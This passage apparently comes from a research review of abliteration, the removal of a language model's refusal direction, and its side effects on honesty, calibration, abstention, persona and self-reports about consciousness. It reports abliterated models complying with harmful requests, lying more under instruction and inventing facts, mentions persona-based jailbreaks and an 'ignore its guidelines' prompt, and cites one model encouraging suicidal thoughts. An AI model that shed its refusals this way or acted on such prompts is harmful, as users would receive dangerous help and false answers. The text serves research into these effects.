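Ordinary models do badly on this test. Góral and colleagues tested seven open models with 1 to 14 billion weights, none of them abliterated, and the models scored between 14.0 and 28.2 percent for honesty. They then computed a direction from pairs of prompts that told the model to act honestly or dishonestly, and added it to the activations as the model ran. Spreading the addition smoothly across layers raised the score of a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights from 20.8 to 38.0 percent, but applying it at a single layer lowered the scores of two Qwen models, one of them from 27.0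 to 24.4 percent. Changing a model's activations can therefore make it more or less honest without retraining, and the effect may not be the intended one.

None of the abliteration studies discussed above used MASK or a similar test, so they provide no direct evidence about honesty under pressure. There is reason to expect an effect, because a model can respond to pressure by refusing to lie, and an edit that removes refusals might remove this one too. But a model playing the press officer can also be honest by admitting to the recall, and nothing in the 2024 experiments suggests that abliteration prevents this.

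The result of such a test would depend on how it counts refusals. For example, an original model might lie in 50 of 100 cases, tell the truth in 25 and refuse in 25. After the edit, it might lie in 70 cases, tell the truth in 30 and never refuse. Both lies and true statements would have increased, so a single score could make the edited model look more honest or much less honest. Researchers who test abliterated models would need to report lies, true statements and refusals separately.

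They would also need to show that the statements they count as lies really are lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that many existing tests leave this unclear. A model playing a dishonest press officer may be acting a part as instructed, without aiming to mislead anyone, a point they illustrate with an item from MASK. Their experiments also suggest that a prompt can sometimes change what a model takes to be true, so a statement that contradicts its answer to a neutral prompt might be honest in that context.

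Both problems are worse for abliterated models because the edit is meant to make them more compliant. If an edited model lies more when a prompt asks it to, it may only be following instructions that the original would have resisted. Smith and colleagues recommend changing details of a scenario to see what the behaviour depends on. For an edited model, one could vary whether the prompt asks for a lie or only makes one advantageous. Extra lies that appeared only on request would be a consequence of lost refusals, but if they also appeared without a request, the edit would have changed the model's honesty itself.

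## Confidence, calibration and saying "I don't know"

A false answer does less harm if the model signals that it may be wrong, and a model can avoid false answers by admitting when it doesn't know. Abliteration could therefore make a model less reliable by changing how sure it sounds or how readily it answers, even if its knowledge and honesty stay the same.

### What calibration measures

Suppose a model gives ten answers with 90 percent confidence each, and seven are right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 percentage points, so it is overconfident. A model that states 50 percent confidence and is right half the time is less accurate but perfectly calibrated.

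Researchers often summarise such gaps as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (*nₘ* / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where *nₘ* is the number of answers in group *m* and *N* is the total. For example, a model might give 50 answers at 90 percent confidence and 50 at 50 percent, and get 35 right in each group. Its accuracy is 70 percent in both, so both gaps are 20 points and the ECE is 20 points too. Its mean confidence is also 70 percent, so comparing only the two averages would reveal no problem.

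A model can get a perfect ECE by stating its average accuracy every time, which doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. The Brier score avoids this problem by averaging the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that always says 70 percent and is right 70 percent of the time has an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.21. To score 0, a model would have to state 100 percent confidence in every right answer and 0 percent in every wrong one.

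*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes between three kinds of confidence, which are the probabilities a model gives to its tokens, the confidence it states, and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly calibrated on another. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.16 and 0.27 for stated confidence, but between 0.03 and 0.11 for token probabilities after a standard correction. Stated confidence and token probabilities each helped to predict when a model would abstain, even after controlling for the other.

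Hedging can also change separately. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) identified 20 internal features specific to statements of possibility and set them to zero in cases that the model had handled correctly. The probability of an expression of uncertainty fell from 0.94 to 0.02, and the model made plain assertions instead. Suppressing random features had no such effect. A small change to the activations can therefore remove hedging, but this doesn't show that these features overlap with the refusal direction.

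Decisiveness is how firmly a model commits to a choice, for example whether it chooses the same option each time someone repeats the question, or whether it answers when it could abstain. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, a model that is 70 percent confident should answer, because it would gain 0.4 points on average. If a wrong answer loses four points, it would lose 0.5 on average and should abstain. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied this penalty. The models' stated confidence stayed the same, as it should, but their decisions about when to answer did not follow from it.

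### Predicting share prices

An experiment published in July 2026 tested how abliteration changes decisions under uncertainty. It compared a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion weights and a Qwen 3 model with 30 billion with abliterated versions of each. The four models predicted whether each of 60 shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks. For each prediction, all four received the same analysts' briefs and debate transcript, and gave a confidence score, their reasons and a critique of their own decision. Each model ran every case five times, for a total of 21,600 decisions across the four models.

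The original models never refused, so the edit had no refusals to remove, and any consistent difference between an original and its edited version would be an off-target effect. These are the changes after the edit:

| Change | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise, all weeks | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Predictions of a rise, weeks when the market rose | +13.8 points | +5.9 points |
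| Predictions of a rise, weeks when the market fell | +9.0 points | +10.3 points |
| Mean stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |

Both edited models also wrote longer justifications and used fewer words expressing uncertainty when they criticised their own decisions. However, they were no more decisive than the original models, as their choices were about as stable over the five runs of each case.

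Each original and its edited version saw the same evidence for the same weeks, so a rising market can't explain the edited models' extra optimism. In each family, the edited model was more optimistic in 16 of the 18 weeks. The edited Gemma sometimes seemed to be the better investor because it bet on rises more often, which helped when the market rose. In those weeks, its predictions would have earned 0.57 percent, while the original's would have lost 0.04 percent. In weeks when the market fell, the edited model's predictions would have lost 0.61 percent, while the original's would have earned 0.05 percent.

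The increase in predicted rises is the best-supported result, because the author registered this prediction before running the final experiment. It is also the only preregistered prediction that the paper presents as confirmed. The author planned to report the length of the justifications but did not predict how it would change, and the result about uncertainty words is exploratory.

The author most emphasizes the finding that the same edit raised Qwen's confidence and lowered Gemma's. This finding is less secure than it sounds, because Gemma's confidence fell by less than one point on a 100-point scale. The confidence intervals for the two families don't overlap, but this shows only that the families responded differently, which would also be true if Qwen's confidence had risen and Gemma's hadn't changed.

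The optimism may also have little to do with prospects for shares. Zhao and colleagues found that subtracting the refusal direction pushed models from "No" towards "Certainly", and predicting a rise may work like a positive answer. The author accepts that the shift could reflect a general positivity or agreeableness. To check, half of the questions could ask whether a share will fall. A more optimistic model would then say "no" more often, while a more agreeable one would say "yes" more often.

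The experiment also can't show that removing the refusal direction caused the changes. One publisher, huihui-ai, made both edited models and has not fully disclosed how, so the edit may have changed more than the refusal direction. The experiment didn't include a model with a random direction removed, which could have shown whether any edit of similar size makes a model more optimistic. All the decisions came from one task in Polish, in which the model played one role.

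The refusal direction could explain the result even though there were no refusals. A request for a share tip resembles a request for professional advice, which models sometimes decline, so its vector may have some component along the refusal direction even when the model answers. Whether removing that component raised or lowered confidence would depend on the sign of the cosine between the refusal direction and a direction for confidence. The author suggests a similar comparison in both models, between the refusal direction and a direction for optimism or caution, but has not carried it out.

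### Errors from number formats and chat templates

In an earlier pilot, the edited model almost never reported low confidence. The pilot used 4-bit versions of both the original and edited models, which save memory by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This rounding slightly changes a model's output, and the two models had been rounded by different methods. When the author repeated the comparison with 16-bit versions, the edited Gemma was slightly less confident than the original. Of the pilot's findings, only the decline in uncertainty words remained. The pilot may therefore have measured the difference in rounding rather than the effect of abliteration.

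The author found a second error in the main experiment. The published files of the edited Gemma included an outdated chat template that garbled the system prompt, so the edited and original models received different instructions. The author discovered this only by checking each prompt's token count against the logs, then discarded the edited Gemma's results and reran it with the original's template.

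Many of the abliterated models available to ordinary users are also compressed, which rounds their weights. If a user finds one more confident than the original, either the edit or the rounding could be the cause.

### Confidence when nobody can know the answer

The share-price experiment measured calibration only if the confidence score was meant as a probability. A score of 0.7 can be compared with the share of correct predictions if it means a 70 percent chance of being right, but not if it only expresses strong conviction. The models also had to state the probability that they were wrong, which would have been easier to interpret, but the author reports that this measure was degenerate, so it is of little use.

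Assume that the score was a probability. All four models did about as well as a coin flip, so the right confidence for every prediction was about 0.5. If the original Qwen model averaged 0.6, it was overconfident by 10 points, and the rise of 0.109 more than doubled this to 20.9 points. A model that is right half the time and always states the confidence *c* has a Brier score of

0.25 + (*c* − 0.5)²,

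so the score would have gone from 0.26 to about 0.294, where lower is better. The same rise would have improved calibration if the original had averaged 0.4. But a confidence below 0.5 makes little sense in a choice between two options, because the model should then choose the other one. The edit therefore probably made Qwen more overconfident on this task, while the change in Gemma was too small to matter much.

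Greater accuracy would have justified some of Qwen's extra confidence, but predicting more rises can't have improved its accuracy much. If 55 percent of the outcomes were rises, switching 7.4 percent of the predictions from "fall" to "rise" at random would have raised accuracy by only 0.074 × (0.55 − 0.45), or about 0.7 percentage points.

The experiment can't establish how accurate each model was, because shares tend to rise and fall together. If all 60 had moved together every week, the 18 weeks would have provided only 18 independent outcomes, and the accuracy would have had a standard error of about 12 points. The comparison between the original and edited Qwen is more reliable, since both were tested on the same weeks. The edited model stated more confidence on the same evidence, with no sign that it predicted better.

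A higher average confidence may also mean only that the model uses the scale differently. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* shows that stated confidence can be far from actual accuracy and still help tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers replaced each stated level with the accuracy of earlier answers given at that level, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell to between 0.005 and 0.032. The same conversion might correct the edited Qwen's numbers on questions where its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On share prices, it had almost no basis for telling them apart, so the best it could do was say 50 percent every time.

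Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish uncertainty that more knowledge could reduce from uncertainty that it could not. Much of these models' uncertainty about next week's share prices is irreducible, whereas a model unsure of a country's capital lacks a fact it could have learned. The edit might affect confidence differently in these two cases, so the Warsaw results are weak evidence about factual questions.

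### The missing measurements

No published study appears to have measured calibration error on factual questions before and after abliteration. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested the side effects of removing the refusal direction in three models, across an unusually broad range of nine areas of behaviour. It included questions on which the model should abstain because the accompanying text lacks the answer, but it did not measure calibration. Du and colleagues looked for the source of overconfidence in chat models but did not study abliterated ones.

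Developers often don't publish a calibration score even for the original model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked developers' reports on recent releases from nine model families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, and found that none included one. Fine-tuning tends to make chat models overconfident, so an abliterated model may be overconfident because the original was. Only a comparison of the two could show what the edit added.

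*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) shows one way to make such a measurement. It suppresses a direction linked to overconfidence to varying degrees and reports the ECE and the Brier score for six combinations of model and question set. Both scores improved at first, but in most cases suppression beyond a moderate strength brought no further gain or made calibration worse. Abliteration removes a direction completely, and the strength of the edit isn't tuned for calibration. If the refusal direction does influence confidence, removing it could easily change confidence too much.

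A comparison would also have to account for refusals. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test with four answer options, counts a refusal as an answer with 25 percent confidence, the chance of guessing right. Suppose a model refuses 10 percent of the questions and answers the rest with 80 percent confidence, for an average of 74.5 percent. If an edit removes the refusals and the model answers those questions with 80 percent confidence too, the average rises to 80 percent, although the model is no more confident on the questions it already answered. This problem is realistic because some models declined many of the test's questions about copyrighted texts. Calculating the scores only on questions that both versions answered would avoid it.

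### Directions for three kinds of abstention

Standard knowledge tests are also bad at detecting when a model says "I don't know" less often, because most give no credit for that answer. If an edited model guessed on 10 of 100 questions where it had previously abstained, and got three right, its score would rise by 3 points despite the seven new false answers.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for the directions behind three reasons to abstain: the question may be ambiguous, the model may lack the knowledge, or an answer may conflict with human values, as with a harmful request. For each reason, they built pairs of questions that shared a sentence frame and differed in one part. For example, a question about when the film *Casino Royale* came out is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, but specifying the 2006 film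 makes it clear. They created questions beyond the model's knowledge by replacing a real name with an invented one, and harmless versions of harmful requests by replacing the harmful action and its object.

The researchers computed each direction as a difference in means over 64 pairs, mainly in a Qwen 3 model with 4 billion weights, and scaled it to length one. They then added or subtracted 16 units of a direction, one layer at a time, while the model answered new questions. Another model judged whether it had abstained. In some middle layers, subtracting a direction reduced abstention for the corresponding reason. Adding a direction increased abstention on ambiguous questions and questions about invented names, but it also made the model decline more questions it should have answered. The model already refused every harmful request, so that rate couldn't rise. Random directions had no clear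 effect in a single comparison run.

At the layers where each direction worked best, these were the cosines:

| Pair of directions | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Missing knowledge and value conflict | 0.190 |
| Ambiguity and missing knowledge | 0.163 |
| Ambiguity and value conflict | 0.092 |

The three directions overlap more than chance would explain, but most of each one is separate from the others.

Some interventions on one kind of abstention also affected the others. Changing the ambiguity direction affected abstention on questions about invented names but not refusals of harmful requests. Changing either of the other two directions affected all three kinds. The cosines can't explain this asymmetry, because the cosine between two directions is the same in either order. One possible explanation is that harmful requests are far above the model's threshold for refusal, so a small change doesn't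 stop it from refusing them. Doubt about an unfamiliar name may be much closer to the threshold.

In one case, the researchers asked who plays a particular character in the film *When We First Met*. The unaltered model reasoned that it didn't recall the character and expressed uncertainty. Subtracting the value-conflict direction, which was meant to reduce safety refusals, led the model to name an actress who does not exist.

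Abliteration could affect such questions less than the method Itai and colleagues used, because it removes only the component already present, whereas they subtracted 16 units from every question. If a question about an invented name extends 3 units along the value-conflict direction, abliteration lowers its reading for missing knowledge by 0.19 × 3, or about 0.6. Subtracting 16 units lowers it by about 3. However, abliteration acts at every layer, which could add to its effect.

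The effect on abstention also depends on how researchers measure the direction. Arditi and colleagues used harmful and harmless requests from unrelated collections rather than matched pairs. When Itai and colleagues built directions this way, the directions had consistently weaker effects on abstention.

### Whether "I don't know" survives

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found much more overlap between these two kinds of refusal than Itai and colleagues did. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched requests. In each set, the model should decline one request because it lacks the knowledge, decline another for safety reasons, and answer the other two. In three chat models and a further-trained version of each, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where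 they were most similar.

If the cosine between the refusal direction and the direction for missing knowledge were 0.75, abliteration would seriously threaten a model's tendency to say "I don't know". Removing the refusal direction would leave the missing-knowledge direction with √(1 − 0.75²), or about 66 percent, of its length, compared with 98 percent if the cosine were 0.19. Safety refusals also seemed to contain more of what the two kinds of refusal share. A probe trained to detect safety refusals was right 80 to 86 percent of the time on refusals due to missing knowledge, but a probe trained on those was right only 58 to 63 percent of the time on safety refusals.

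The choice of requests may explain part of the overlap, because the sets cover sensitive topics such as personal data and cybersecurity. One question frame asks how to find somebody's phone number, and the version that tests knowledge uses an invented person. A model may decline that version because of privacy rather than because the person doesn't exist, which would make it a safety refusal. Son and colleagues also kept only the sets in which all six models declined and answered as intended, which favours cases with a clear decision to refuse. Their behavioural tests added directions to requests the models would normally answer, so they don't show what removing the shared part does.

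A direction for "I don't know" can also reflect an answer's wording more than the model's lack of knowledge. In the small Qwen model studied in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, nearly every admission of ignorance began with a phrase about the model's knowledge cutoff, and the probe for abstention mostly detected that this phrase was coming. Two studies can therefore use the same name for different things, which may be why the cosines they report differ so widely.

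The overlap with refusal seems smaller for questions that have no answer. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) uses impossible problems in mathematics and programming, such as finding the cotangent of −540 degrees, which is undefined. In 11 models, a single direction separated impossible problems from solvable ones well, but the models often answered the impossible ones anyway. After the researchers removed what solvable problems have in common, the cosine between this direction and the refusal direction averaged 0.087.

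Abliteration does not make this correction, and without it the cosine averaged 0.24 and reached 0.78 in one case. Du and Hu attribute most of this larger overlap to shared topics and formats. Abliteration also removes the part of the overlap that comes from topic and format, and it is unclear whether later layers use that part in producing an answer. The models almost never responded to impossible problems with a plain refusal, so there was little abstention of that kind to lose.

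The most direct evidence comes from *Two Refusals or One?* (Aaliyan, 2026), a workshop paper that tested removal itself. In a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, the directions for safety refusal and for missing knowledge had an average cosine of 0.049 across layers and never more than 0.183. Removing the safety direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 16 percent. The model still declined 88 percent of the questions it couldn't answer, compared with 82 percent before, a difference that could be due to chance.

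Aaliyan found similarly small cosines in a Qwen and a Gemma model, at −0.039 and 0.123, but measured behaviour only in Llama. Those Llama results fit the earlier finding in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that models kept declining many impossible or incomplete requests after the safety direction was removed. Abliteration therefore doesn't necessarily remove a model's ability to say "I don't know", and apparently left that ability intact in at least one model. Itai and colleagues' work still gives reason to expect the ability to weaken somewhat in other models, especially on questions where the original model was already close to guessing.

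To find out how much, researchers would have to give original and abliterated models both unanswerable and answerable questions. If a model declined 80 of 100 unanswerable questions and 10 of 100 answerable ones before abliteration, and 70 and 0 afterwards, it would now make up answers to ten more unanswerable questions but also attempt the ten answerable ones it used to decline. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many of those ten attempts are right and how much harm the made-up answers do.

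## Persona and what the model says about itself

Some attackers get past a model's refusals with the kinds of persuasion that work on people. One hypothesis is that their prompts change the model's persona, the character it presents to the user. Arditi and colleagues mention this hypothesis when they contrast such attacks with their edit. They write that their preliminary experiments suggest the edit doesn't change a model's "chat personality" or its behaviour outside refusal.

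### What the preliminary experiments covered

The experiments cover one model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The researchers gave the original and edited versions a random sample of harmless requests and published three pairs of replies. The three requests were for a summary of a successful small business, a list of foods native to Mexico, and the difference between system and application software. The replies in each pair are nearly identical, though the original model ends the business summary with the company's number of customers and the edited one ends with its valuation.

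Requests like these give a model little chance to show a personality, because they don't ask for opinions or advice and each conversation ends after one reply. The researchers compared the replies by reading them and reported no scores. They also had the models choose the most probable token every time, so the edit could have shifted the probabilities considerably without changing a word of the replies. Chat software usually picks tokens partly at random, which would make such shifts visible.

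One experiment asked a model, before and after the edit, which of five requests it should accept. Both versions accepted a detective story and a list of sights in Paris, and both rejected an explicit story, instructions for making a weapon and a racist manifesto. But the edited model complied with nearly all harmful requests, so its answers no longer matched its behavior. Its reasons were also incoherent. It rejected the weapon request because it was a factual question and not a request for a creative response.

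The tone differed too. The original model began by stating which requests it would reject, while the edited model began, "What a delightful set of queries!" One reply is weak evidence, but this is the only printed example of the models describing their own behaviour. The experiments support a narrower claim, that one model's replies to short factual requests hardly changed. They could easily have missed a change like the edited models' optimism in the Warsaw share-price experiment.

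### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for representations of personas in the activations of three open chat models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They chose 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. They asked every character 240 questions meant to bring out differences, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. Another model rated how fully each reply played the part, and the researchers discarded replies that didn't. They averaged the residual stream over the remaining replies to get vectors for the characters.

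They analysed these vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70 percent of the variation among characters. The leading direction was very similar in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters at the other. The model's default character was almost at the consultants' end, but nearer the middle on the other main directions.

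The Assistant Axis is the average vector for the default character minus the average for all fully played characters. Like the refusal direction, it is a difference in means, but it compares characters instead of requests. In the middle layer of each model, its cosine similarity with the leading direction was above 0.71. The pretrained version of one model, Gemma 2, had nearly the same main directions as the chat version, so the distinctions between characters probably come largely from ordinary text.

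Lu and colleagues tested what the axis does by adding multiples of it to the models' activations as the models ran, a technique called steering. When told to act as a lawyer, an unsteered model typically said it was a language model that could give legal advice. Models steered slightly away from the Assistant end more often claimed to be the character, and stronger steering often made them speak in a mystical, theatrical style. Steering towards the Assistant end reinforced helpful and harmless behaviour. The axis also influenced whether jailbreaks that give the model another persona succeeded.

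Removing the refusal direction may leave a model's persona unchanged, even though changing the persona can affect refusal. Later layers might use the position along the Assistant Axis to compute whether to refuse, while the refusal direction doesn't affect that position. As with other traits, the direct effect of abliteration on the persona depends on the cosine between the refusal direction and the Assistant Axis.

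A model's persona can also drift without any edit. In a conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, the unedited Llama 3.3 moved away from the Assistant end over several turns and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Questions about a model's own workings also tended to cause drift, whereas coding and other well-defined tasks kept the models in their default persona. Most of the harmless requests that Arditi and colleagues printed are well-defined tasks, so a difference between an original and an abliterated model might appear only in longer or more personal conversations.

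### Detecting an injected concept

Researchers can check some of what a model says about itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a test in which they add the vector for a concept, such as bread, to the residual stream. The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so on half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about. Because the researchers know when they injected something, they can count both correct detections and false alarms. These are the rates for Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights:

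| Reply | Original | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reports an injection that took place | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Reports it and names the concept | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| Reports an injection that did not take place | 0.0% | 7.3% |

The researchers used a fairly weak injection for this comparison because stronger ones made the edited model incoherent. They found similar results in four other models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They think fine-tuning teaches models to deny having thoughts, and that this suppresses reports of detection. To test this, they trained unedited models to prefer replies that affirm having thoughts over replies that deny having them, and detection rose substantially.

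The edit also raised false alarms, so it may have made the model more likely to say "yes" to any question, but this would not explain most of the rise in detection. If the edit had only turned 7.3 percent of all "no" answers into "yes", with or without an injection, detection would have risen from 10.8 percent to about 17 percent. It rose to 63.8 percent. If half of the trials had injections, about 90 percent of the edited model's "yes" answers would be correct.

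The edit may simply have lowered the amount of evidence the model needs before it reports an injection. Suppose each trial produces an internal reading of how unusual the activations are. The readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 without an injection and 1.8 with one. If the model says yes only when the reading exceeds 3.04, it reports about 11 percent of injections and gives a false alarm about once in 850 trials, which a test could miss. If the threshold drops to 1.45, it reports about 64 percent of injections and gives false alarms about 7 percent of the time. These rates are close to the measured ones, even though the reading carries the same information at both thresholds, so the measurements don't show that the edited model is better at telling the two cases apart.

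The original model named the right concept in 43 percent of its detections and the edited model in 38 percent, which is some evidence that the additional reports reflect the injections. However, injecting a vector for bread can make the word "bread" more likely even if the model has detected nothing, so naming is a weaker test than it seems.

Injecting a concept can itself push a model towards answering "yes". The paper reports that Victor Godet found this effect in another model, even on questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3. To test whether it explained their own results, the researchers steered Gemma from one concept towards another and then in the opposite direction. If detection depended only on a push towards "yes", at most one of the two directions should trigger it. Among pairs of concepts that the model often detected, both directions triggered detection 23.3 percent of the time. A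 push towards "yes" therefore can't by itself explain detection in the original model, but this experiment doesn't show what caused the additional detections after the edit.

The researchers also found features in later layers that favour a "no" answer unless an injection suppresses them. The leading feature behaved similarly in the edited model, so the edit doesn't seem to work by disabling this default "no". The researchers caution that the test is highly artificial and isn't evidence of consciousness.

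### Claims of consciousness

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, removed the refusal direction from three models during inference. They asked each model to rate, from 0 to 10, whether it was conscious, sentient, an agent or a person, and whether it had a soul. They asked each question 100 times. The average rating across the five questions and three models rose from 2.17 to 4.77.

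They also asked how far other things have minds. Ratings rose for chatbots, machines, animals, and natural things such as mountains and the wind, but the small rise for humans could be due to chance. These are some of the ratings before and after removal:

| Question | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model conscious? | 5.34 → 6.29 | 1.88 → 7.56 | 0.00 → 0.15 |
| Is it an agent? | 4.92 → 6.30 | 2.91 → 7.83 | 0.05 → 3.37 |
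| Is it a person? | 2.64 → 4.42 | 1.04 → 7.38 | 0.00 → 0.11 |
| Do mountains, trees and the like have minds? | 5.73 → 6.52 | 0.76 → 4.66 | 0.41 → 1.61 |
| Do humans have minds? | 6.91 → 7.27 | 6.64 → 7.96 | 7.72 → 7.77 |

The smallest model accounts for about five-sixths of the average rise in the consciousness rating, while the larger Gemma's rating stayed close to zero. Yet removing the refusal direction eliminated typical refusal phrases from at least 95 percent of both Gemma models' replies to harmful requests, so a model can stop refusing almost completely and still deny that it is conscious.

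Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training suppresses the attribution of minds, and that removing its effect makes the models more like people. Their survey of 500 Americans only partly supports the second claim. People gave animals an average rating of 6.25, and the edit brought the models closer to this, from 4.04 to 5.59. But people gave chatbots an average of 2.57, and the edit moved the models further from this, from 2.41 to 4.39. It also moved them further from people's ratings of machines and natural things. On 95 items from the US General Social Survey, on topics such as religion and hope, the edit brought the models' answers closer to people's overall.

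A possible mechanism is that the directions for refusing and for claiming consciousness are partly opposed. In the fine-tuned Llama, the cosine between them averaged −0.17, so removing the refusal component tends to raise the reading for consciousness. The cosine was −0.07 in the pretrained model, so fine-tuning seems to have made the directions more opposed. But the researchers computed this refusal direction from refusing and complying replies, while the one they removed came from harmful and harmless requests, so its cosine with the consciousness direction could be different.

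### A suppressed report or a readier yes

*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of 115 models, argues that developers train models to deny having experiences or preferences, which makes their self-reports unreliable. If so, removing the refusal direction could uncover reports that training had suppressed.

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) gives this reading some support, though it isn't direct evidence about abliteration because it didn't remove the refusal direction. It found that suppressing features linked to deception and role play sharply increased models' claims of experience, while amplifying the features reduced such claims. If the claims were only a performance, one would expect the opposite. The interventions produced no such claims on three control prompts, so they didn't make the models claim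 experience in every context.

When an edit removes a trained denial, the model's new statement may still be false. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) makes this objection to another experiment by Kim and colleagues, who computed a "consciousness vector" from the difference between replies that affirm consciousness and replies that deny it. Adding the vector raised the models' average self-rating to 7.04. Šekrst argues that the vector encodes the tendency to give one kind of report rather than the other. The experiment therefore shows that the report depends on whatever produces it in the model, but not that it depends on the state it describes.

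Removing the refusal direction is less circular, because the direction comes from harmful and harmless requests. Kim and colleagues found that 253 of the 260 harmful requests did not attribute human qualities to machines. But by Šekrst's standard, a statement is evidence about a model's inner state only if it refers to that model and depends on that state. The rise from 2.17 to 4.77 meets neither condition on its own, since the researchers changed the activations and had no independent measure of consciousness to compare with the ratings.

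The models' ratings of their own minds did not differ significantly from their ratings of chatbots in general, either before or after the edit, so they may not have been describing themselves in particular. Kim and colleagues think the pattern of ratings suggests some degree of self-reference, but a model that applied its general opinion of chatbots to itself would give the same result.

Šekrst's own experiments show how easily such statements change. A chat model with about 1 billion weights denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies. When prompted to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. When asked to write a diary as itself, the same model described a human life in 24 of 25 entries, including walks by a river and a jog through a park. Some of what a model says when it stops denying consciousness may therefore come from human writing in its training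 data rather than from a suppressed report about itself.

The denials are no better as evidence. Šekrst counted the phrase "as an AI language model" in the text used to train the models. It was absent from one pretraining collection and appeared 0.28 times per billion tokens in another, but it appeared roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion in the sample replies used for fine-tuning. These results come from very small models, but they are a reason not to assume that a model's statements about itself are true, either before or after editing.

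Šekrst also found that without the chat template, fine-tuned models mostly stopped describing themselves as they had been trained to. An abliterated model with a faulty template, such as the edited Gemma in the Warsaw experiment, could therefore describe itself differently for reasons unrelated to refusal.

The other reading is that the edit made the models more likely to agree. In the questions about minds, a higher number always means a stronger yes. Kim and colleagues also asked about 13 supernatural or disputed things, including werewolves, astrology and the Loch Ness monster, and on average the edited models expressed stronger belief in every one. A general tendency to agree could explain this increase, while the release of suppressed reports about the model's own mind could not. That tendency would also fit the push towards "Certainly" that Zhao and colleagues found.

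A general tendency to agree doesn't explain all of the changes either. The larger Gemma's rating for being an agent rose by more than 3 points, while its ratings for being conscious or a person barely changed. The question defined an agent as something whose actions are explained by states resembling beliefs and desires, which is easier to claim for a language model than a capacity for experience. Accuracy on true-or-false questions about short stories also stayed about the same after the edit. A strong tendency to answer "true" would normally lower accuracy on the false statements, although gains on the true ones could offset some of the loss.

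Several controls could separate these readings:

- **Questions with a known answer.** If an edited model also gives higher ratings to the claim that a television has a heartbeat, it has become readier to agree. Kim and colleagues used a related control in their geometric analysis, replacing mental qualities with physical ones such as durability, and found no significant shift. The same comparison with the models' ratings would test behaviour.
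- **Opposite wordings.** The General Social Survey includes both "I'm always optimistic about my future" and "I hardly ever expect things to go my way". Like asking whether a share will rise or fall, such pairs separate agreement from optimism.
- **Random directions.** As with TruthfulQA, copies with a random direction removed would show whether the change has anything to do with refusal.

*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) shows why random directions are a useful comparison. It studied models' reports about prefills, text that someone else placed at the start of a model's reply. Removing the refusal direction brought what the paper calls the recognition gap to within 6 percent of zero in all six edited models. In Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights, the gap was 2.4 percent after removing the refusal direction and averaged 17.6 percent after removing random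 directions. But in a Qwen 3 model with 14 billion weights, removing one random direction narrowed the gap about as much as removing the refusal direction did.

The injection test is the best evidence that the unedited model's self-reports were suppressed, because the injected concept is present and the edited model's positive answers are mostly correct. But the edit may have made the model more likely to say yes in general, which could be checked by asking it questions unrelated to its own activations. The consciousness ratings are much weaker evidence, since the model's belief in unrelated things rose too and nobody knows what the correct ratings are.

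### Whether "sociopath" fits

Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, likened abliterated models to "sociopaths". The word usually refers to a person who understands that an act will hurt others but feels no concern or remorse. Part of the comparison fits the evidence. Kabir and Tiganj's abliterated Llama still rated harmful requests as serious violations of a safety policy, yet complied with them. A person who did the same might well seem to have no conscience.

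A model that complies with harmful requests can be dangerous without wanting to cause harm. The tests of harmful compliance show what an edited model does when a user asks for something harmful. Evidence of malice would be harm that nobody asked for, such as sabotaged code or cruel advice in reply to an ordinary question. The comparisons on harmless work, including the translations for the Swiss court, contain no reports of such harm.

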